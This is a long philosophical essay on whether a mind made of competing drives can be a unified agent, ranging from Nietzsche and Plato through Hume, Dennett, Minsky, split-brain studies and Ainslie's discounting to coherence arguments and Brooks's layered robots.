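In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche describes the soul as a society of drives and affects (roughly, feelings and emotions). In section 19, he analyses willing as a relation of command and obedience among several ingredients, including a commanding thought and a feeling of command. But it isn't obvious how something without a mind of its own could give or follow orders.

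In *Virtuous Homunculi*, Riccardi bases his account of dominance between drives on David Hume's definition of a master as someone whose situation gives him the power to direct another person's actions. This definition doesn't mention any right to rule. Similarly, Riccardi thinks one drive dominates another if it is disposed to prevent the other from leading to action.

This can happen in two ways. Drives compete for a person's attention and other mental resources, as in Ken Gemes's example of someone who meets a fairly large animal. Hunger would lead her to look for the quickest way to reach it, and the drive to survive for the quickest way to escape. If the drive to survive is stronger, looking for an escape will leave her no attention for planning a meal. A drive can also produce feelings that inhibit its rivals. Riccardi illustrates this inhibition with Nietzsche's description of criminals,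 whose liveliest drives society punishes until they become mixed with suspicion, fear and dishonour. In time, the criminals come to experience these drives as alien. This resembles the smoker's fourth method, except that the criminals did not choose it.

On Riccardi's reading, unity would be a stable ranking of drives. The smoker would have it if her fear of disgrace regularly checked her craving, and would lack it if the stronger drive changed from hour to hour. However, a ranking can be stable even if the person doesn't identify with the dominant drive, as with Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose ranking is very stable with the craving at the top.

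Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick's reading could handle the addict better. They think a drive's rank depends on whether the other drives recognise its right to win, not on how often it wins. The addict's craving could then be strong without ranking high. This would bring Nietzsche close to Korsgaard, who distinguishes an official's authority from a citizen's strength. But Riccardi objects that recognising a right requires abilities that only whole persons have. Clark and Dudrick compare drives to primates, which have social ranks without conscious beliefs about them. The comparison doesn't help much, because primates can perceive and feel, and drives can't. Riccardi's reading is therefore easier to defend, although it offers less as an account of full agency.

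### A mind with one tyrant

In section 6 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche writes that every drive would like to be "the legitimate master of all the other drives". In *The Gay Science*, he describes fanaticism as a kind of hypnosis in which a single point of view takes over a person's senses and intellect. Riccardi explains fanaticism as a single drive's control over all the person's mental resources, which he considers an extremely unbalanced distribution.

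The fanatic can still be unified on all three readings. On Leiter's, the fanatic's drives may all push the same way. On Katsafanas's, he may keep to his commitments through great hardship, although he would lack the ability to suspend a decision easily, which Nietzsche also considered a mark of strength. On Riccardi's, his ranking of drives is extremely stable.

A fanatic's unity depends on what has happened to his other drives. If fear and shame only hold them back, he is still divided, and he may lapse when the fear weakens. But Nietzsche claims in section 119 of *The Dawn of Day* that a drive can wither within days or months if nothing satisfies it. A fanatic whose other drives had withered would make every decision from the same standpoint for as long as his obsession lasted, so it would be arbitrary to deny that his will was unified.

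Nietzsche has other reasons to think badly of the fanatic. In Section 109, he compares a domineering passion to a tyrant who wants all the food for himself, and says that a few people can restrain it by encouraging their other passions for a while. Simon May, whom Stern quotes, attributes to Nietzsche the ideal of a person with as many different drives as possible, each as strong as possible, all organised by a single idea. On this view, unity is valuable only in someone with many strong drives, and the fanatic falls short of the ideal because he has too few active ones.

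### Are drives little agents?

Nietzsche writes that drives interpret, evaluate, command and even philosophise, as people do. Peter Poellner concludes that Nietzsche treats drives as agents. If Poellner is right, Nietzsche has explained one agent by putting many smaller ones inside her, and each raises the same questions about unity. Irwin made a similar complaint about Plato's account of appetite.

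Riccardi distinguishes two mistakes such theories can involve. One is to attribute to a part of the mind something only a whole person or animal can have, such as pain. The other is to explain an ability by citing a part that already has it. He thinks words like "command" are harmless if we can replace them with a description that avoids both mistakes. Daniel Dennett defended this method by breaking the mind down into simpler and simpler parts, until each does a job a machine could do. In Riccardi's account, "this drive commands that one" partly means that the first tends to cause feelings that inhibit the second. This description doesn't require either drive to be conscious.

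Katsafanas replies instead that drives can evaluate and interpret only as parts of a whole organism. In the cashier example, the man himself sees a snub, and his aggressive drive explains why he sees one.

Stern doubts that this account avoids treating drives as little agents. Katsafanas says that drives make certain things "salient", or noticeable, and Stern points out that making something salient to someone can be an intentional act, which requires knowing what is there. But it doesn't have to be intentional. A sore tooth has no intentions, yet it makes a person notice every mouthful of cold water.

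Stern has better evidence in *The Gay Science*, where Nietzsche says that conflicting drives know how to make themselves felt by each other and how to hurt each other. Riccardi would read this figuratively. He notes that Georg Schneider, a psychologist whom Nietzsche read, also wrote of one drive gaining dominance over others, and meant only that it was the strongest. This reading is reasonable for "dominance" but less convincing for drives that know how to hurt each other. Someone can hold a theory of drives without believing that drives are little agents, though Nietzsche did not always do so.

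### Whether Nietzsche had a theory

Stern argues that Nietzsche didn't have a theory of drives. Such a theory should explain what drives are, how we know about them, and how they relate to conscious deliberation, and Stern finds that Nietzsche contradicts himself on all three.

Nietzsche calls revenge a drive in one place and an affect in another. His drives include fear, tenderness, obedience, doubting, and even one for "gentle sunlight and little talking". He insists that people can't know their own drives, yet he confidently explains famous people and whole societies by theirs. He also gives at least four accounts of deliberation: drives overrule it, drives manipulate it, it has no effect on action, or it is only a relation among drives. Some of these seriously conflict. Stern observes that the mafia would rig a trial only if the verdict made a difference, and in the same way drives would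 have no reason to manipulate deliberation that had no effect.

Section 560 of *The Dawn of Day* is especially hard to reconcile with the account of self-mastery in section 109. In section 560, Nietzsche says that people can tend their drives as a gardener tends plants, and that letting the drives fight it out among themselves is only one option. But on the account in section 109, whatever does the tending would itself be a tool of the drives.

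Katsafanas attributes some of the contradictions to Nietzsche changing his mind. He argues that before 1883, Nietzsche assumed that a will would have to be free of prior causes, and concluded that nobody has one. Nietzsche later dropped this assumption and distinguished strong wills from weak ones. Katsafanas therefore reads the denial of the will in *Twilight of the Idols* as rejecting only a will that causes itself. This reading is hard to reconcile with the claim that the will "no longer moves anything", which is about the will's effects, not its causes. Stern also finds most of the conflicting positions in both early and late books. He suggests that Nietzsche was trying different ways to attack the belief that people know their reasons for acting and act on them.

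Stern is probably right about Nietzsche's books as a whole, but this does not refute the argument of section 109. One motive can restrain another without a ruler above them, whatever Nietzsche wrote elsewhere. Stern does not object to a theory that Nietzsche merely inspired, provided its author admits where it departs from Nietzsche.

His point about the variety of drives raises a more serious problem. If a love of fairness and a habit of doubting are both drives, the claim that only a drive can resist a drive comes close to meaning that only a motive can resist a motive. Plato could have agreed with that, since reason in the *Republic* has desires of its own.

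### Who has a right to rule

Plato and Nietzsche both compare the soul to a political society and rank its parts. They also agree that strengthening one desire can weaken another. Plato makes this point with his image of the stream, and Nietzsche makes it with his fifth method.

Plato and Nietzsche disagree about authority. Plato thinks that reason ought to rule even in a man ruled by lust, because only reason can know what is good for the whole soul. Nietzsche gives no drive such a right, and treats the intellect as a tool of the drives. Even on Clark and Dudrick's reading, a drive would have a right to rule because other drives recognized it, not because it knew the good.

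Nietzsche also accuses Socrates and Plato of believing that right knowledge must lead to right action. The accusation doesn't fit the *Republic* very well, because Leontius knew that he shouldn't look at the corpses and looked anyway.

Because no drive is the rightful ruler in Nietzsche's account, he can admit that a contented tyrant is as unified as a philosopher, which Plato could not. But he then has trouble explaining why the smoker controls herself if she quits and loses control if she smokes, since one drive beats another in both cases. Katsafanas's account of strong wills offers the answer that she decided to quit, so only quitting carries out her decision. But this treats the motive that came from her decision as more her own than the craving, even when the craving is stronger. The relative strength of her drives can't explain why that motive would be more her own.

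## The unified self as a useful fiction

If the smoker gives up cigarettes, she will credit herself rather than say that her fear of disgrace overcame her craving, even if Nietzsche was right that this is what happened. Some philosophers and scientists think the self she credits is a fiction, though one that people could hardly do without. They disagree about what kind of fiction it is and how much of agency remains if they are right.

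### Looking for the self

In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume reports trying to observe himself. Whenever he looked, he found heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure, but never anything that had these perceptions. He concluded that a person is only a "bundle or collection of different perceptions" that follow each other very quickly.

Hume argued that the unified self is a fiction. He held that every genuine idea comes from an impression, meaning an original sensation or feeling. The idea of a self that stays the same throughout life would need an impression that stays the same throughout life, and nobody has one. In his view, people believe in such a self because each perception leads so smoothly to the next that they mistake a series of related things for one lasting thing. They make the same mistake when they think of a ship as the same ship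 after repairs have replaced much of it.

Hume's failure to find a self through introspection is weaker evidence against one than it seems. If people can observe only perceptions in themselves, his failure may show only that the self isn't a perception. His report also concerns what people can observe, whereas Korsgaard's argument is about how they have to think of themselves when they decide.

Hume's bundle has some order, because its perceptions cause one another. He compares the soul to a republic that remains the same even when its members, laws and constitution change. Korsgaard also compares a person to a state, but she thinks the constitution is what unifies it. Hume's republic needs only causal ties, and an unwilling addict has as many of those as anyone else. Hume's comparison therefore explains how a person can last through change, but not how she could have a unified will.

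### A centre of gravity

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) agrees with Hume that nobody will ever see a self, but he compares the self to a centre of gravity, a concept physicists find very useful. A chair's centre of gravity has a location but no mass or colour. You can predict whether a tipped chair will fall by checking whether that point is still above its base, but it would be a mistake to look for the point among the chair's parts. Even if some machine's centre of gravity always coincided with one iron atom in its crankshaft, the atom would not be the centre of gravity. Dennett thinks that no brain cell could turn out to be the self either, because the self is an abstraction that helps people predict and make sense of what a human being does.

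Dennett also compares the self to a character in a novel. There is no answer to whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, because nothing in the stories settles it. Some questions about a real person may also have no answer until she settles them by what she later does and says.

To answer the objection that characters need authors who already have selves, Dennett imagines a computer that isn't conscious but prints a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". He then puts the computer on wheels and gives it a camera. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert's story soon includes a blow from somebody who looks like you. If the robot gets stuck in a closet, it calls for help. We could follow both the story and the robot's movements by talking about Gilbert, although no part of the machine is Gilbert. Dennett thinks a human brain similarly produces an autobiography whose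 main character is the self.

In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) denies that calling the self a fiction means people are wrong to believe in it. He says the self is no more an illusion than the Equator is. But his earlier essay says that people have a modest unity of behaviour, "enhanced by an illusion of greater unity". The two statements are compatible if the self is a legitimate abstraction that people describe as more unified than it is, just as a chair has a centre of gravity even if somebody guesses wrongly where it is.

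The word "narrative" seems too narrow, because a person's story about herself is only one of the things that help us predict what she will do. A friend who wants to know whether the smoker will keep off cigarettes should probably pay more attention to her habits than to her announcements. Huck Finn thinks he is too weak to do right, which is a poor guide to what he will do for Jim. *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity* (Sebo 2013) keeps Dennett's analogy between the self and a center of gravity but drops the emphasis on narrative, which seems an improvement.

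### Simple processes with nobody in charge

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, tried to explain how a mind could work without a self to run it. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he describes a child building a tower of blocks. A process he calls Builder only switches on other processes, which start the tower, add blocks and stop when it is high enough. Adding a block requires further processes to find it, grasp it and put it in place. Minsky calls all these processes "agents", but none is an agent in the ordinary sense, and none could build a tower alone.

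In Minsky's model of the mind, some processes control others, but none controls them all. When a child plays with blocks, Builder, a process for building towers, competes with Wrecker, a process for knocking them down. Both belong to a larger process for play, which competes with the processes for eating and sleeping. Minsky proposed that a process grows weaker if the processes under it remain in conflict. If the two stay deadlocked, the child loses interest in the blocks and goes to find something to eat, without any process having decided between building and wrecking.

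Minsky recalls that when he was getting sleepy over a problem, he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. The annoyance kept Minsky working for a while, even though the problem did not interest Challenger. Like Nietzsche's methods of self-mastery, the trick works by setting one motive against another.

Minsky's theory shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically require an intelligent part that directs it. The best-known evidence on whether human brains work this way comes from a patient whose hemispheres could not share the information they received.

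### The chicken claw and the shovel

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a split-brain patient, a boy known as P.S. They showed him a snow scene on the left and a chicken's foot on the right at the same time, and asked him to point to related cards. As *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* explains, the snow scene reached only his right hemisphere and the chicken's foot only his left, but both hemispheres could see all the cards. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which went with the snow, and his right hand pointed to a chicken.

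The researchers then asked P.S. why he had chosen the shovel. He replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speech depended on his left hemisphere, which had received no information about the snow. But he could see his left hand pointing to a shovel, and he immediately gave a reason that fitted what he saw.

Half of his answer was correct, since he had picked the chicken because of the claw. The other half was a confabulation, a false explanation that the speaker sincerely believes. The experiment is good evidence that a person can invent a reason for his own action without noticing that he is guessing. It doesn't show that he chose at random or made no choice, because a shovel was a sensible match for snow.

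The result's implications for people with intact brains are less clear. Gazzaniga believes that the unity of normal life is also an illusion, and Dennett agrees. Part of their case is a trick that some split-brain patients use to name an object held out of sight in the left hand. If it is a pencil, they may press the point into the palm. Pain signals reach both hemispheres, so the patient can then say that the object is sharp and start guessing. Gazzaniga thinks the surgery more likely revealed this resourcefulness than created it. He may be right, but a talent for filling gaps doesn't show how many gaps there normally are, and P.S. could have said that he had seen snow if his corpus callosum had been intact.

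An earlier test shows that a spoken self-description can also leave things out. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, asked P.S. what job he would pick, but showed the word "job" only to his right hemisphere. He spelled out "automobile race" in Scrabble letters. When they asked him aloud soon after, he said he wanted to be a draftsman. P.S.'s right hemisphere could handle an unusual amount of language, even for a split-brain patient, so other patients' stories may have gaps that nobody can detect in this way.

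### Bargaining over a cigarette

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks that people have wills but that a will is a kind of bargain. *Breakdown of Will* (Scott-Kakures, 2002), a review of Ainslie's book of the same name, explains the theory. A person has many interests, each based on some reward, and they compete to determine what she does. A smoker, for example, has an interest in cigarettes and an interest in her health. Neither is in charge, and whichever has the greater expected reward at a given moment wins.

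Which of a person's competing preferences wins can depend on timing. Ainslie asks audiences to choose between a $100 cheque they can cash now and a $200 cheque they can cash in three years. More than half usually take the $100. When he offers $100 in six years or $200 in nine, nearly everybody prefers the $200, although the extra wait is still three years.

Ainslie explains this by hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a future reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. A standard formula is

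value now = size of reward ÷ (1 + *k* × delay),

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose that a cigarette at eleven o'clock gives the smoker 6 units of pleasure straight away, and that doing without gives her 10 units of better health a day later. If *k* is 1 per day, her options have these values:

| What she is choosing | Smoking | Not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's cigarette, a day ahead | 3.0 | 3.3 |
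| Today's cigarette, at eleven | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Today's and the next six, all at once | 15.6 | 17.2 |

A day ahead she prefers not to smoke, but at eleven she prefers to. If she decides for the whole week at once, she prefers not to smoke even at eleven, because six of the seven cigarettes are still some way off. Her preference could not change in these ways if her rewards lost the same proportion of their value each day, which economists call exponential discounting. Waiting, or adding more days, would then change the values of both options by the same factor.

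She can do even better by smoking today and abstaining for the other six days. That plan is worth 18.2, which beats 17.2, but tomorrow she will have the same reason to make another exception. According to Ainslie, she resists because she treats today's choice as a precedent. If she thinks that smoking today means smoking all week, she has to choose between smoking all week, worth 15.6, and abstaining all week, worth 17.2. She needn't be certain. Suppose that abstaining today would ensure a week without cigarettes, and that smoking today would lead her to smoke either every day or only today. She will then abstain if she thinks the chance that she would smoke every day is more than about 38 per cent.

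In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) supports this with a thought experiment by John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary. Whether she smokes now matters only if her future smoking is still undecided. This is a little too simple, since she might refuse because she had promised her daughter, but it captures why "just this once" is so tempting.

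The experimental evidence is mixed. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four experiments on choosing rewards in series, three of which had positive results. In two of them, people became more patient when the experimenters suggested that their first choice would usually predict their later ones, and more patient still when the first choice settled all the others. Ainslie admits that the effects in such experiments have not been dramatic, and that exponential curves fit the financial choices of about half of adults better than hyperbolic ones.

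*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) reports nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in similar calculations that involved no delay, which suggests that people's choices about money partly reflect mistakes with difficult sums. This weakens the cheque evidence for the curve. It is less clear that such mistakes explain why someone throws out her ashtrays on Sunday and wants a cigarette on Monday, or why animals show the pattern too.

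Scott-Kakures also raises a philosophical objection, which he takes from Bratman. Yesterday's abstinence may help the smoker predict what she will do today, but a prediction isn't a reason to do it. Ainslie's best answer is that her expectations affect what happens. After a lapse, people who have been resisting a temptation often lose confidence and find the next one harder to resist. In one experiment he cites, alcoholics felt cravings when they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not they had. If a cigarette today would damage the smoker's confidence and make her more likely to smoke tomorrow, she has an ordinary reason to refuse it.

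In Ainslie's theory, "bargaining" is a metaphor, because a smoker's interest in health can't negotiate with anything. The smoker has to remember what she did, predict what she will do and see today's cigarette as one of many. The theory has no inner ruler to enforce her resolutions, but it still relies on a person who can think about her whole week.

### Three different denials

Hume, Dennett, Minsky and Ainslie all deny that people have an inner ruler, a part that surveys all their motives and decides between them. Even if these writers are right, people could still be agents, and their stories about themselves could still be true.

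Suppose the smoker says that she quit because she was afraid of lung cancer. If that fear did lead her to quit, what she says is true, whatever else went on in her head. It would be false only if she meant that a central self had considered the fear and approved it, and most people don't mean that when they explain themselves. P.S.'s story about the shovel, by contrast, was false because he gave the wrong cause.

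The lack of a part of the mind that rules the rest would rule out agency only if the agent had to be that part. If the agent is just the human being, as Mele holds, a person can decide to quit through many processes working together, just as she can digest lunch without a part that supervises digestion.

A person can be an agent even if their self-story is thoroughly false. Don Quixote believes he is a knight fighting giants. He is wrong about both, but he charges at the windmills on purpose. He may fall short of self-governed agency, because he couldn't recognise a true description of much of what he does. Defenders of the strict form of the unity thesis would need a separate argument to show that he isn't an agent at all.

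### When a story makes itself true

In *The Self as Narrator*, Velleman (2009) accepts much of Dennett's picture but denies that the self people invent is fictional. He compares inventing oneself to a rabbit pulling itself out of a hat, but argues that it is possible because a story can guide the person who tells it. People want their actions to make sense to them, so they tend to do what they have said they will do. The smoker tells herself that she is going to spend her break on a walk. Partly because she has said so, she puts on her coat and goes, which makes her story true.

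In Dennett's thought experiment, a computer turns the events that happen to a robot into a story about a character named Gilbert. Suppose the computer also steered the robot wherever the story said Gilbert was going next. A sentence about Gilbert's plans would then help explain the robot's movements, and it would be odd to insist that the sentence was mere fiction.

In *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, Hiller argues that if there are no real selves to begin with, telling stories can't bring them into existence. This is a fair objection to the view that a story produces a new being. Velleman's point can survive it, because the human being who tells the story already exists, and the story gives her conduct a certain order.

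A person's story about herself can make itself true only about things that depend on what she believes about herself. Saying "I'm going for a walk" can make it true, but saying "I no longer crave nicotine" usually can't, and no amount of conviction could have made a chicken shed P.S.'s reason for choosing the shovel. A story can also make itself true without being good for the person. Ainslie describes a student who loses her nerve when she tries to speak in class. She may decide that she can't speak in class, and stop trying. She has settled a conflict and now acts consistently, but she has given up something she wanted to do.

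A person need not have only one story. *One Self per Customer?* describes someone who moves smoothly between her roles, and she could have a different story to guide her in each.

Whether a person's story of a unified self is a fiction or a real form of organisation depends on whether she would act differently without it. A chair falls in the same way whether or not anyone has heard of centres of gravity. A smoker's belief that she has quit is more like money, another of Dennett's examples of an abstraction. Banknotes buy bread only because people accept them, but they really do buy it. If the smoker refuses cigarettes partly because she believes she has quit, the belief helps to unify her will. If she would refuse them anyway because they now make her sick, the belief only describes a unity that her nausea produces.

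## Whether a set of uncoordinated drives can be an agent

Nausea can keep a smoker off cigarettes even if she doesn't tell herself a story about having quit. Many animals presumably have no stories about themselves, yet their drives usually work together well enough to keep them alive. We can see more easily in these animals than in people how much coordination something needs to count as an agent.

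### Three ways of combining drives

A small animal might have two drives, one to hoard nuts and one to line its nest with moss. It would keep the nuts and moss in the same hollow tree, which has little room.

Suppose an animal has one drive to hoard nuts and another to line its nest with moss. If nothing coordinates the drives, each moves whatever muscles it can affect, so the animal's jaw closes on a nut because of the first drive and opens again because of the second. If the drives compete for control, the stronger one at any moment moves the whole body, so the animal hoards for a while and then lines its nest. If the animal weighs the drives against each other, both influence every choice, and it might leave a nut outside because its nest is short of moss.

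Only the uncoordinated animal clearly fails to act. Each of its drives has a goal, but its movements don't, since it gets neither the nut nor the moss and makes no adjustments that would help. It therefore lacks even minimal agency, much like Korsgaard's imagined person whose brain halves send conflicting signals to the limbs. The case would be different if each drive had its own limbs, as when the split-brain patient Joe drew a hat with one hand while denying that he had seen anything. Both drives might then achieve something, and it would be unclear whether there was one agent, two or none.

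### The argument from interpretation

Donald Davidson argued that nobody could have only one belief. To think that some ice is melting, you need many other beliefs about ice, water and cold, and most of them must be true, or nothing would make your thought a thought about ice. Beliefs and desires also depend on each other. We can say a woman walks to the fridge because she wants milk only if we also suppose she thinks there may be some inside. We interpret people by looking for the combination of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of everything they say and do. The less coherent someone's behaviour is, the less reason we have to attribute any particular belief or desire to them, and something wholly incoherent would have no beliefs or desires.

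Davidson defends this last step against the objection that a person could have beliefs nobody is able to discover. He argues that a belief's logical connections with other beliefs are part of what makes it that belief. Suppose a man says that his brother is taller than he is, denies that he is shorter than his brother, and is just as careless about what follows from his statements on every other subject. This man has no belief about height for us to discover.

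Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how we predict behaviour. In a strategy he calls the intentional stance, you treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. You start by assuming perfect rationality and lower the standard where you have to. Dennett holds that anything for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions really does have beliefs and desires. He applies it to clams, which keep their shells shut until they are convinced that a danger has passed, and even to thermostats.

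The strategy fails with the uncoordinated animal, because no set of beliefs and desires helps predict its twitching. It can work well with the animal whose drives compete. If that animal hoards in the morning and lines its nest in the afternoon, we can predict most of what it does from two desires and a timetable. The argument from interpretation therefore rules out agency in the uncoordinated animal, but not in the animal with competing drives.

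*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that an object counts as an intentional system only if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational. Nobody could refute the claim that the uncoordinated animal wants to twitch exactly as it does, but that claim wouldn't help us predict the next twitch. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott (2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formal measure. Roughly, something is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a certain goal helps to predict what it does. The measure applies to either a single goal or a class of possible goals, so the result depends on which goals we include. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for the animal in the tree, since the observer's choice of which goals to test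 doesn't determine whether predictions about nuts come true.

A more important limit is that the argument concerns beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Davidson thought that only creatures with language have these, so on his view the animal lacks them however well its drives work together. But drives can direct behaviour at goals without mental representations, so a creature could have minimal agency without any beliefs for an interpreter to find.

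### Davidson's divided mind

If people must be largely coherent to have beliefs and desires at all, it is puzzling that they act against their own better judgement. Davidson took an example from Freud's case study of the Rat Man. A man trips on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he worries that it is sticking out, so he gets off, walks back and returns it to the path. Davidson adds that the man thinks going back isn't worth the time and trouble, all things considered.

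The man has a reason for going back, so he acts intentionally. But he also accepts the principle that he should do what he judges best, and his wish to move the branch makes him ignore that principle. His wish is a reason to move the branch, but it isn't a reason against the principle. So one of his mental states affects another without giving him a reason for the change.

Davidson observed that one person's mental state often causes another person's without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower to tempt you into my garden, my wish for your company causes you to want a closer look, but it isn't your reason for wanting one. He proposed that a single mind can have parts that affect each other in the same way. Each part needs its own supporting beliefs, expectations and desires, and must be more coherent than the mind as a whole. Davidson allowed the parts to overlap and denied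 that they had to be little agents.

*Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses an objection from John Heil, who thinks we can explain irrational action without dividing the mind. A man who insults a student against his better judgement may just want to do so more than his ranking of reasons would suggest. This explanation is simpler than Davidson's, and it may be enough to explain the insult. Davidson also wanted to explain how the man's principle could fail to affect him while he still held it. In both explanations, the man acts for a reason.

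Davidson's division of the mind into parts doesn't help explain how bare drives could make up an agent. When a smoker takes a cigarette against her better judgement, both sides of her conflict draw on the same knowledge of packets and lighters, and each has further beliefs and hopes to support it. A drive to hoard nuts has no such knowledge, beliefs or hopes to support it. Davidson also didn't think division was purely a defect. A woman who sets out to change one of her habits acts on values that lie outside the habit, and he thought a theory that couldn't allow for irrationality couldn't allow for this kind of self-improvement either.

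### Shea's coherence condition

Both of these arguments treat coherence as part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. Realists about mental representation think that beliefs and desires are states inside a system, such as patterns of activity in a brain, that stand for things and play a part in the system's calculations. Realism does not guarantee coherence, as Nicholas Shea points out in *Representation and Agency*, a summary of his 2026 paper on what it takes for an AI system to be an agent. A realist can establish that a system represents one goal, and then ask separately whether it represents another. Sprevak and Fallon (2026) call this approach piecemeal in *Intro to the Symposium*. It allows for a system that pursues each of its goals in ways that ruin the other.

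Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants her friends to think well of her. To get much of either, she has to give the two goals a fairly consistent weight. If she gorges herself on the main course and then refuses her favourite pudding to look restrained, she loses her friends' good opinion and misses the pudding.

Shea uses "coherence" in a deliberately loose sense, to mean that an agent doesn't undermine with one action what it was trying to achieve with another. He argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that make them trade off their goals in a stable way, and that realists should add this condition to their accounts of agency. He treats it as a matter of degree, separate from how sophisticated a system is at representing its goals and working out how to reach them. Greater sophistication makes coherence more urgent, because a system with more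 elaborate ways of choosing has more ways to undermine its own goals. Shea thinks this is why so much incoherence is normal in human beings.

Shea says that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this condition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, describes an evaluation protocol called FIT-Eval that scores coherence separately from purpose, but "coherence" there means that a system's reasoning is rational and consistent. A system could reason flawlessly about each of its goals and still trade them off erratically.

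Shea's condition resembles the graded form of the unity thesis but demands less than a unified will, because a system could make stable trade-offs without having a standpoint of its own. He supports the condition by arguing that a system without stable trade-offs will be bad at achieving any of its goals, however well it calculates from moment to moment. This shows that coherence makes agents more successful. But a chess player who keeps weakening the side of the board she has just defended is still playing chess, though badly, so it takes a further argument to show that coherence also makes a system more fully an agent.

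The further step is most convincing for the least coherent systems. If a system's goals interfered with each other so badly that its calculations made no difference to what it achieved, we would have no reason to describe its behaviour as directed at those goals. Above that minimum, the chess player example suggests that extra coherence makes a system better at being an agent without giving it more agency.

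### Nuts and moss

Suppose the animal's drives compete for control, and its tree contains ten nuts and ten clumps of moss. When the drive to hoard is stronger, the animal throws out three clumps of moss to make room for two nuts. When the drive to line the nest is stronger, it throws out three nuts to make room for two clumps of moss.

| | Nuts | Moss |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 |
| After hoarding | 12 | 7 |
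| After lining the nest | 9 | 9 |
| After eight such rounds | 2 | 2 |

It would have done better to stay asleep.

Now suppose that the animal always values a nut at *v* clumps of moss. Swapping three clumps for two nuts is worthwhile only if 2*v* is more than 3, so *v* must be above 1.5. Swapping three nuts for two clumps is worthwhile only if 3*v* is less than 2, so *v* must be below about 0.67. No number meets both conditions, so the animal will make at most one of the two swaps, and these swaps can never leave it with less of both.

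A fixed trade-off prevents this kind of waste, but it doesn't make the animal's priorities sensible. If the animal valued a nut at a hundred clumps of moss, it would empty its nest of moss and perhaps freeze. The trade-off should also change with circumstances, since nuts matter more in December than in May. The animal needs a stable way of responding to the seasons, though an observer who watched it for only a few days might have trouble telling these adjustments from instability.

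It doesn't have to weigh nuts against moss, though. A reflex that stopped it from throwing out whatever it had already stored would leave it with ten of each. Shea's condition may cover this, because he asks for mechanisms that have a certain effect, not for a particular kind of calculation.

Even without the reflex, the animal acts. It throws out the moss to make room for the nuts, and it pulls harder if a clump sticks. Its day is a failure, as Jeremy's evening was, but both failures consist of actions.

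### Preferences that go in a circle

Another version of the argument from self-defeat concerns preferences. A man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and he will pay 10p to exchange any drink for one he prefers. He starts with juice and pays a trader 10p to swap it for coffee, another 10p to swap the coffee for tea, and another 10p to swap the tea for juice. He now has the same drink and is 30p poorer, and the trades can repeat until his money runs out. Economists call someone in his position a money pump.

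AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* reconstructs the general claim that whatever you care about, you do best to give things consistent numerical values and maximise the expected total. Such values would keep someone from being trapped by circular preferences, because tea can't have a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than juice, and juice a higher number than tea. *Agency and Coherence* adds that in a world without other agents, an incoherent creature would fall into such traps only by chance, but coherent competitors will exploit it on purpose.

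The example shows that anyone who acts on preferences like these whenever he gets the opportunity will pay money and get nothing in return, but not that he isn't an agent. He makes each exchange to get a drink he prefers, and the trader can exploit him only because she can predict what he will do from what he wants, which makes him an excellent subject for what Dennett calls the intentional stance. He may never meet such a trader, and if he does, he could see where the exchanges are leading and refuse the third one.

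The example also doesn't show that a coherent agent must be able to rank everything. The woman who had to choose between a job abroad and staying near her ill father may prefer neither, without thinking them equally good. If she thought them equally good, an extra £1,000 from the employer would make her prefer the job, and it probably wouldn't. Her preferences are incomplete but not circular.

Her preferences alone don't rule out exploitation, but she can avoid it. Suppose she has accepted the job with the extra £1,000. She could give it up to stay with her father, and later give up staying to take the job without the money, which would leave her £1,000 worse off for no reason. But she has no preference for either change, whereas the man prefers every exchange he makes. She can therefore prevent the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having turned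 down the job with the money, she would refuse it without. Following this rule takes only a modest kind of unity over time, because she must remember what she has given up and fit her later decisions to it, but she doesn't have to rank the job against staying with her father.

Some people think of a coherent agent as one that maximises value on a single fixed scale for as long as it exists. If agency required this, there might be no agents. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* tentatively rejects this standard, partly because it does not help predict what humans and other animals do.

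### Robots without a central controller

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began building robots that had no central controller. Other mobile robots then typically used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through it and only then moved. Brooks gave his robots several layers, each connecting sensors to motors in its own way. In a robot called Allen, the lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles, a second made it wander by picking a new direction about every ten seconds, and a third made it head for distant places. The higher layers could override signals in the lower ones, which would keep working if the higher ones failed.

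The robot Allen's layers could act together as well as take turns. When Allen wandered, its second layer combined the direction it had picked with a push away from anything nearby, so the robot kept roughly to its course but curved around a chair. One small part of the robot made this fixed trade-off between two tendencies, which shows that a system can weigh its drives without anything in charge of the whole.

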